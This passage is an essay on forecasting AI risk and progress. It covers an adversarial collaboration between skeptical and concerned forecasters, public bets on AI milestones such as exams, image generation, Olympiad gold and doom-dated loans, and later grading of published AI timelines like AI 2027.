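| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
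| The US economy grows 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

The skeptics wanted real-world evidence of dangerous behavior. Many of them thought that arguments about what an advanced AI would want showed that a danger was possible but not that it was likely. They would also give weight to a panel of top superforecasters becoming 90% sure that a technology capable of wiping out humanity would exist by 2100, which fits their view that killing everyone is very hard.

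Even after the most alarming events in the table, the median skeptic would put the risk at about 1%. That might matter more than it seems, since one skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The concerned participants looked for reassurance mainly to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An accepted theoretical solution would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2% but would not change the median skeptic's. Skeptics who had never found the theoretical case for danger convincing had no reason to change their estimates because of a theoretical solution.

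For both camps, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Nine skeptics considered whether alignment researchers would change theirs, and seven said the answer would make no difference to them. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they could not persuade the skeptic now, a later change in their views might not matter. The concerned participants gave somewhat more weight to the superforecasters. The researchers who ran the study think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than deferring to their friends. Either way, each camp would learn of the change mainly from sources it already trusted, as the partisans in the polling experiments did.

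Some of the topics people argue about most were useless as cruxes. The median person in each camp would not change their estimate of AI risk after rapid American growth, AI systems writing review articles and hit apps unaided, or a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release. Several participants pointed out that the economy had grown by 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI. Most progress in AI abilities would not sway the skeptics either. They were 70% sure that AI would be able to write long programs without errors by 2030, and would not change their estimates if it could.

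The two groups' forecasts of extreme economic growth were far apart, but this didn't help them agree. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2071, and the skeptics gave it 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten participants said that such growth would raise AI risk, eight that it would lower it, and four that it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign only that such AI existed.

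### A crux that has already come true

The mathematics question in the table covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). Under the study's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, decides how the question resolves, but it only has to judge whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

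The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the result favors the skeptics' forecast by two to one. People who doubt AI risk do not always doubt AI's capabilities, and on this question the skeptics expected more from AI than the concerned participants did.

By their own estimates, neither camp should now change its mind much. The median skeptic had put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, and the median concerned participant had put it at 20% and about 24%. But the question covered only whether AI would solve one by 2030. A skeptic whose view depended on slow AI progress also has some reason to react to how quickly the solution came, although nobody committed to doing so.

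The deadline for the events that mattered more to the skeptics is 2030. Someone will have to survey superforecasters again that year to settle the question about their opinions.

### Why the camps still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the disagreement came from misunderstanding, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, or deeper differences in how people judge evidence.

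A common explanation for the result of the 2022 tournament was that the two sides misunderstood each other. At the end of the new study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the researchers found that each camp described the other's case well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The researchers call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" is more accurate.

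The two camps' different ways of estimating the risk could account for much of the gap. One concerned participant observed that skeptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while the concerned list what must go right for it to survive. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival instead takes five steps, each with a 95% chance given the ones before, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Both sets of guesses sound reasonable, and the results are close to the two camps' starting medians. Neither method is inherently better, but either can mislead if some of its steps aren't really necessary.

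The groups' different expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the gap between them when each question is considered separately. Nobody asked how several surprises together would change the forecasters' estimates. If two events each multiplied a skeptic's odds by ten, and were independent evidence, an estimate of 0.1% would rise to about 9%. Real surprises would probably share a cause, so the true figure would be lower, but asking about events separately still understates how much the skeptics might move. Better questions may also exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested another way to find them, in which experts built branching networks of questions.

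The camps agreed more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics thought that robots would lag behind software, that some tasks would still need people, and that companies and governments would be slow to adopt new systems. The concerned replied that AI would speed up its own development.

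This agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on including outcomes much milder than extinction, and because nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median forecasts were still 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned.

The best-supported explanation is that the camps trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and clever predictions usually fail. The concerned started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to follow an argument through several theoretical steps. Another commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned may not favor theory in general, since anyone predicting a break with history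 has to rely on theory when there is no past example.

A third commenter replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign against it. The commenter also thought that the concerned had more to lose by changing their minds. If they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster who moves from 0.1% to 2% gives up very little. But superforecasters could also lose their reputation for not falling for dramatic stories. The study didn't measure anyone's motives, so it can't show which side's motives mattered more.

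Opponents in other adversarial collaborations have reported more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually run studies together and seen the results, whereas participants in the AI-risk collaboration relied mostly on one another's arguments.

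### Recruitment, funding and wording

The organizers chose people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far typical superforecasters and AI experts differ. With 11 people on each side, the ranking of most cruxes could also be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their samples at random, only a few cruxes consistently ranked near the top.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation with researchers who work on reducing long-run risks to humanity, paid for the study and suggested many of the concerned participants. The organizers gave the skeptics background reading on the danger, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, and invited them to question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts. They don't describe giving the concerned similar reading from the skeptical side. The study was therefore a better test of whether skeptics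 could be persuaded than of whether the concerned could be. Any bias from the funding would presumably have favored the case for concern, which makes the skeptics' lack of movement more credible.

The wording of some questions also made them less useful. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had solved alignment, which gave the skeptics little reason to trust the verdict. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong found several definitions confusing, and thought the requirement that an AI copy itself might be much harder to meet than the others, since leading models run on specialized hardware and setting one up would take a team of human engineers. Participants may also have interpreted the same words differently. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might expect "evades shutdown" to come true on a technicality, while someone who fears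 it might imagine a system defying a government.

People's answers also changed with the time they spent on them. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a slightly clarified version of the question, the median was 17%, meaning that the disasters would lower the estimated risk. Individual answers in the hour-long exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

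Concerned participants had also said that new AI laws would hardly affect their estimates. Their median was 20% if the American government adopted at least four of twelve proposed policies, and 23% if it did not. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study, one from 60% to 30%, because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger. Unlike Tetlock's experts, who had changed their minds less than they promised, these participants changed their estimates more than their answers had implied, and in response to something milder than a law.

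## Public bets on AI progress

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration doubted that AI was dangerous, but most of them expected it to become very capable. Capability skeptics, who expect AI progress to be slow or to stall, are easier to bet against, because the two sides only have to agree on a task AI can't yet do and a deadline. Several well-known writers have made such bets, usually for small sums.

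### Bryan Caplan's exams

In January 2023 Caplan, who was proud of never having lost a public bet, made one with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan 2023), Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan will grade its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A- on at least five. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid in advance. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thinks an exam or its grading is unfair.

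Caplan's reason was that, by his estimate, at least 95% of heavily promoted technologies promise far too much, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like "mass hysteria".

Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He had first suspected that the training data included the answers on his blog, but friends assured him that it didn't. GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90, also an A, on a new exam from that fall. Caplan quoted the Gospel story of doubting Thomas in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

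Caplan did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett was cautious too. He graded GPT-4 on the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure such a system could win the bet. As of December 2026, the bet has two years left.

Caplan changed his forecast much more readily than Tetlock's hedgehogs had, but mainly about what AI could do in an exam. In a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, he was still "skeptical that AI will do anything dramatic anytime soon" and compared it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024 or at most half as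 large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky profits on average if he is right that the chance is above one in six. Caplan's position is consistent, since a system can pass exams without changing the economy much, but it also means that losing on the exams would do little to change his wider view.

### Barnett's own losing bet

The year before, Barnett and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, had taken the other side, betting against people who expected very powerful AI soon. They would win if no more than one of a list of milestones was reached by the end of 2025. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, lists several of the milestones on its page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, including a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 80% on a test of competition-level programming, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away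 at close to human speed.

In 2023, long before the deadline, Barnett wrote that he would clearly lose. In a comment on Manifold, he explained that his forecasts of AI progress had been too slow and that he had chosen the milestones without noticing that he would lose if past trends continued. He did not blame bad luck or the wording of the question. Barnett studied AI trends for a living, so he was presumably under more pressure to get them right than to defend his old forecast.

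### Scott Alexander's pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, the blogger worried about AI who lowered his estimate of the danger after the 2022 tournament, bet a reader called Vitor $100 about image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw everything in a description but mixed up how the things fitted together. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". Vitor thought an AI would need a real understanding of the world to solve them.

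Alexander reprints the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. There were five descriptions, including the fox and a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw each one ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

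Alexander claimed victory after only three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and professional raters at Edwin Chen's data-labeling company judged that Imagen had got one of the five descriptions right. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Chen's team tested newer models and counted two correct descriptions.

That second test went against people who expected faster progress. On Metaculus, 85 forecasters had together put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90% (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022), which gives them a Brier score of 0.81. Prediction market users had put it at 62%, by Alexander's account, and some of them reacted by abusing Chen. Blaming the judge let them keep their forecast of AI progress, much as Cohen had blamed the replacement temperature record.

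On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT drew all five descriptions correctly on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander took the result as support for his view that human understanding differs from an AI's pattern-matching only in degree. He did not mention that his original forecast of "a few months" had been wrong by more than two years.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed in *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behavior and apologized. In a comment on the blog of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, Vitor said that allowing ten attempts had made the AI's job too easy. He had realized this soon after making the bet, but would not pull out over it.

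His point about the terms is correct. A model that draws each description correctly one time in ten has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 77% chance of doing this for three or more of the five descriptions. Such a model would therefore probably have been good enough to win the bet. But the 2025 model was far better than that, so the generous terms did not decide the outcome.

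In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander was "on strong grounds" in claiming he had won the bet, but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to understand a whole through its parts. He also suspected that the bet's descriptions, which had been on the internet for three years, had leaked into the training data. Alexander replied that the model did as well on new descriptions of similar difficulty, but admitted that it still failed on a harder one with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

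In the comments on Alexander's post, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that training on more data would not by itself stop AI systems from making false statements and reasoning badly. AI companies have since added other training methods, so later progress does not cleanly test that claim. As Tetlock allowed for his experts, forecasters need not give up a conditional prediction if the condition was never met. This defense would be less convincing to anyone who had understood the original claim as a forecast that AI would stall.

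Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that runs to the end of 2027. One of Alexander's readers summarized it as requiring an AI to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, and assumed in 2025 that everyone agreed this hadn't happened. A year later, OpenAI's solution to the Millennium problem on fluid flow makes a Nobel-caliber discovery look much closer.

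### Olympiad gold

Both parties to the best-documented bet on AI progress are AI-concerned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to improve fast but fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, expected more abrupt jumps. After a long argument in 2021, they looked for a disagreement that would resolve soon. They settled on whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold there. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8%, close to the experts' figure in the 2022 tournament, and Yudkowsky's at 16%.

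Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", since a bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI won, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since 0.92/0.84 is about 1.1. A reader objected that one question deserved much less weight than that because neither man had studied it carefully, and Christiano largely agreed.

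He also wrote down in advance, in more detail than most public bettors, how losing to a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI passes human ability very suddenly, from 30% to perhaps 50%. By the averaging rule, the absence of a gold should have lowered the 25% to 23.7% and the 30% to 28.3%.

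Christiano began explaining his likely error before the result, in a 2025 comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said that people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that wanting to be consistent with his first, even lower guess had probably kept his final figure down. He added that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

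In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Google DeepMind also announced a gold. Christiano had thought the most likely winner was specialized theorem-proving software in a year with easy problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's statement that its model used only general-purpose techniques, so the result should have surprised him more than the 8% suggests. The Manifold market on the bet resolved in December 2025, after he confirmed he had lost. The discussion under his original post records the concession but no new figures for 2040 or a hard takeoff.

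Yudkowsky's win was modest, since he too had thought a gold was less likely than not. In 2016 he had underestimated AI and lost a bet that DeepMind's program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### From capability to danger

Christiano linked an AI winning a mathematics medal to a more dangerous kind of AI development only because he held a theory connecting the two. An AI-risk skeptic who rejects such theories can watch an AI win every medal and see no reason to worry more.

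By the averaging rule, if someone gave an event probability *P*, learning that it happened can multiply her estimate of the risk by at most 1/*P*. The median skeptic in the 2023 collaboration was already 90% sure that AI would outperform people at nearly all important mental tasks by 2100, so becoming certain of it could raise a risk estimate of 0.10% only to 0.11%. Someone who doubted AI's capabilities and gave the same event a 10% chance could raise her estimate as much as tenfold and still be consistent with her earlier probabilities. Bets on AI progress therefore put pressure on people whose confidence in safety depends on AI being weak, but very little on other skeptics.

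Caplan seems to have had both kinds of doubt. After GPT-4 got its A, a reader of Bet On It asked him whether he would worry if AI's abilities had arrived five years early and AI safety work was five years behind. In 2026 Caplan accepted that AI had developed much faster than most people expected, but he still answered "Bah!" to the idea that it could cause human extinction. He had conceded that his base rate failed for exams. If the same base rate had been part of his reason for dismissing extinction, he should have become a little less confident about that too.

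Such bets also settle little because two opposed camps expect to win them. AI enthusiasts expect fast progress with large benefits and think the warnings are overdone. They would have predicted the pictures, the exam grades and the gold medal as confidently as the AI-concerned did, so the results have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two camps' views. When Alexander wins a bet, enthusiasts can count it as support for their own view.

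Skeptics sometimes make the same mistake. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a new bet in 2026 and called him "an AI enthusiast", in a passage that appears among the comments on Alexander's blog, but Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at 20% or more. After the picture bet, one of Alexander's readers accused him of "cynical elation at the fall of man", and another pointed out that Alexander was worried about AI.

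The largest recent bet has the same limitation. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprints the terms that five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Ignoring interest, the first group profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 60/300, or 20%. The terms in Moll (2026) measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and include only humans in the population. A win for the first group would show that AI (or something else) had transformed the economy, but the participants in the 2023 collaboration could not agree on whether growth like that would make catastrophe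 more or less likely.

### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A person who expects extinction gains nothing from being owed money afterwards, and a person who doesn't expect it can offer any odds without risk. Financial engineering does not help much. The blog Strange Loop Canon imagines a banker selling an "AI Collapse Linked Note", but both the payer and the recipient would still have to be alive for it to pay out.

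Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this problem in 2017 by reversing the order of payment. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If it has ended, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 until then.

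The terms imply a break-even probability. Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world in time, and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. Over the thirteen years, $100 would grow to 100(1 + *r*)¹³. In return Yudkowsky owes $200 with probability 1 − *p*. The two are equal when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

At 2% interest, (1.02)¹³ is about 1.29, so *p* is about 35%. If repayment is certain and both men can borrow and lend at 2%, Yudkowsky profits on average when the chance of doom is above 35%, and Caplan when it is below. Even someone who gave doom by 2030 a 20% chance should therefore have taken Caplan's side.

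In 2026 Caplan made the bet again with Greg Colbourn (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if humans survive to the same date. The table shows the break-even chance of doom for both bets, counting the second as four years long.

| Interest rate after inflation | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colbourn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
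| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | none | 27% |

Caplan could have doubled his money without any bet by earning 5.5% interest, so he called the first bet primarily a wager that interest rates would stay below that level. If the rate were 10%, which some borrowers pay on credit cards, Yudkowsky would have gained even if he was certain that humanity would survive. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and answered that it was valuable because it put two prominent people on record.

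However, Yudkowsky commented that his bet with Caplan did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance." He said he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. The bet therefore doesn't prove that he expected the world to end by 2030.

Colbourn is also the borrower in a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which runs to the end of 2027. He told his opponent, Vasco Grilo, that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Their beliefs were so far apart that almost any terms would suit both of them, so the bet shows little about how sure either man is. Grilo made the bet to raise money for animal welfare.

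Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they obviously should. That follows only for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who gives doom a 10% chance over four years should be willing to pay about 2.7 percentage points a year more in interest than she otherwise would, because she sees a 90% chance that she will have to repay the loan. Spending her savings would be reckless. People who worry about extinction may also care about much more than their own spending.

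### What a bet reveals about the bettor

Prepaid bets depend on the borrower's honesty and solvency. One of Caplan's readers thought the most likely way for Caplan to lose money was for someone to forget or refuse to settle in 2030. If Caplan assumed a 10% chance of that, his break-even probability of doom at 2% interest would drop from 35% to 28%. Another reader pointed out that if Yudkowsky became convinced the end was near, he would have less reason to keep money for repayment. Colbourn has offered to stake up to $250,000 and has a rental house to sell if he loses, but he has had trouble finding a way to guarantee the payment.

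Bets can be useful even though the sums are often trivial for the people betting them. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post mocked the idea of signaling sincerity "about the most weighty matters of the day" with an amount that hardly affects one's income. But the Olympiad bet, which involved no money, was the most informative of the bets because Christiano said beforehand what each result would mean to him.

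Willingness to bet also depends on wealth and temperament, and refusing a bet for such reasons doesn't show what someone thinks about AI. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argued for judging people by whether they bet. One commenter replied that being wrong in public already hurt enough, and another complained that Caplan's stakes were too small to hurt. In *Resorting constantly to bets can be bad for optics*, a discussion among effective altruists, some people said that betting excludes those without spare money and that they found the habit alienating.

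Betting records can also make bettors look more skilled than they are, because bettors pick their own questions and opponents, which tournament participants can't do. One reader said that Caplan's real skill was "finding people to make bad bets", and another said he could build a perfect record by betting ten believers in imminent hyperinflation that they were wrong. Yudkowsky was still impressed by Caplan's record, but it didn't predict how Caplan would do in his bet on AI's performance on his exams, where his usual method of trusting base rates failed within three months.

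### Onlookers

Nobody seems to have surveyed the audience of these bets before and after a result, so the evidence about onlookers is anecdotal and comes mostly from commenters on AI blogs.

The clearest case of a changed mind came after Barnett conceded that he would lose his bet on slow progress. One reader found it disquieting that slow progress was looking less plausible, and another asked, perhaps jokingly, whom to defer to now to keep believing in it. They had trusted Barnett's judgment, so his change of mind influenced them. This matches the prediction by participants in the 2023 collaboration that they would learn most from people on their own side.

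Wins by the other side impressed people less. A reader of Alexander congratulated him but thought neither he nor Vitor needed to "update very much", since earlier models had failed and the successful one came out close to the deadline. The reader was too lenient, because Vitor had expected the problem to last well past the deadline. When the Olympiad bet ended, a reader of Christiano's post wrote that he had lost track of the two men's underlying disagreement. Michael Vassar, who bet $500 against an Olympiad gold by 2026, asked his opponent how winning such bets could lead to "people actually updating", according to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

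DeBoer offered to bet that AI would not cause drastic changes in the American economy by February 2029, including the loss of half the jobs in any official occupational category. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance of winning but added that this did not mean he shared deBoer's skepticism about AI.

AI results seem to have changed more minds than anyone's forecasting record has. In early 2022, traders on Manifold put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at around 40% to 58%, far above either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's figure. The price rose sharply when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard in 2024, and reached 93% after OpenAI announced its gold in July 2025. Alexander Wei, who helped build OpenAI's system, recalled in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* that in 2021 he had forecast a score of only 30% on the MATH test by July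 2025 and thought everyone else too optimistic.

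## Published AI forecasts and their scores

Wei forecast one number for one test, but a few people have published accounts of how AI would develop year by year, with dozens of dated claims that anyone can check. Many of the dates have passed, and readers and the forecasters themselves have graded the claims.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worries about an AI catastrophe, published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. It forecasts the next five years of AI as a story. He wrote down what would plausibly follow from the technology of the day in the next year, then repeated the exercise for each year after that. He expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then have the models write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine models into "bureaucracies" whose members check one another's work.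 Engineers now call the notes chain of thought and the bureaucracies agent frameworks.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, grades 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were fully right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven fully right out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's who had not checked them all. Another grader would have given somewhat different marks. For example, the grader considered the claim that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 among the worst, while a reader called it "completely on the money".

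The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on its effects on society. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked him about his misses. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. On propaganda, he agreed he was "probably just wrong", but also thought the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. This is a belief-system defense that is hard to check. He was franker about his successes, saying he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

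### What a record found afterwards proves

The essay is famous because its forecasts proved accurate, and few people reread forecasts that proved wrong. If 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of five events with a 50% chance of happening, about 31 of them (1,000/32) will get all five right by luck.

Now suppose that ten of the thousand have real skill and get each event right 80% of the time. About three of them will have perfect records, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and so will 31 lucky guessers. A person with a perfect record then has only about a one in ten chance of being skilled. A reader who forgets the 966 people without perfect records, and assumes at first that skill and luck are equally likely, would put the chance at 91%. If all 34 then forecast five more events, about one skilled person and one guesser would be perfect again, so the chance that someone who is still perfect is skilled would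 rise to just over half. It is worth waiting for a record that starts once people know whom to watch, because nobody can leave the failures out of it.

Many of Kokotajlo's claims depended on one belief, that language models would keep improving if companies made them bigger and trained them in the obvious ways. Someone who held that belief in 2021 would have been right about many things. The essay's success is therefore better evidence for the belief than for Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster.

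Daniel Kokotajlo already had an audience when his next major forecast, AI 2027, came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens with his 2021 essay and the sentence "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write AI 2027.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two others published AI 2027 in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far surpasses human abilities by the end of the year. They thought 2027 was the most likely year but did not claim to be sure of it.

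The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved in the AI 2027 scenario's first year with the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the group judged that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

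The authors could have graded themselves by a more flattering method. The mean score of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they averaged by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph.

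Their next grade, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts the pace at 70% to 90%. It is less comparable because it leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and some of the predictions about computing power. The update discloses this, but a reader who saw only the two headline figures would overestimate the improvement. In the update, the group also says its biggest numerical error was expecting AI to matter much more to the public by now, and acknowledges that China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story predicted.

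The grades for the story's descriptions are even more subjective. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rated most of them on pace, and one commenter contrasted the rigor of its numerical grades with its treatment of the rest. For example, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead, while the review estimated the real lead at zero to two months. Another reader asked how that could be graded without naming the company in the lead.

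### How the forecasters' own dates moved

Over many years, Kokotajlo and Lifland have also stated the dates by which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 50% likely to have arrived. The table uses the history of these estimates in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
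| 2018 | about 2070 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

The 2018 figure is reconstructed from a Metaculus forecast in which Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040.

Lifland's reasons are especially useful because he began as something of a skeptic. In 2021 he discounted early dates partly because he thought people who go into AI safety tend to favor them. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests whose results the 2022 tournament's participants mispredicted, and he made his own date ten years earlier. He partly attributes a later change, from 2038 to 2035, to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. His listed reasons do not include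 another forecaster being proved right.

When the AI Futures Project published longer forecasts at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group objected that newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. The most likely year can come well before the median because the possible later dates stretch on for decades. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two years later since the scenario came out. The newspapers were right about the direction of the change but exaggerated its size, and readers who had never believed the scenario could take the story as an admission of defeat.

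The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly thanks to AI.

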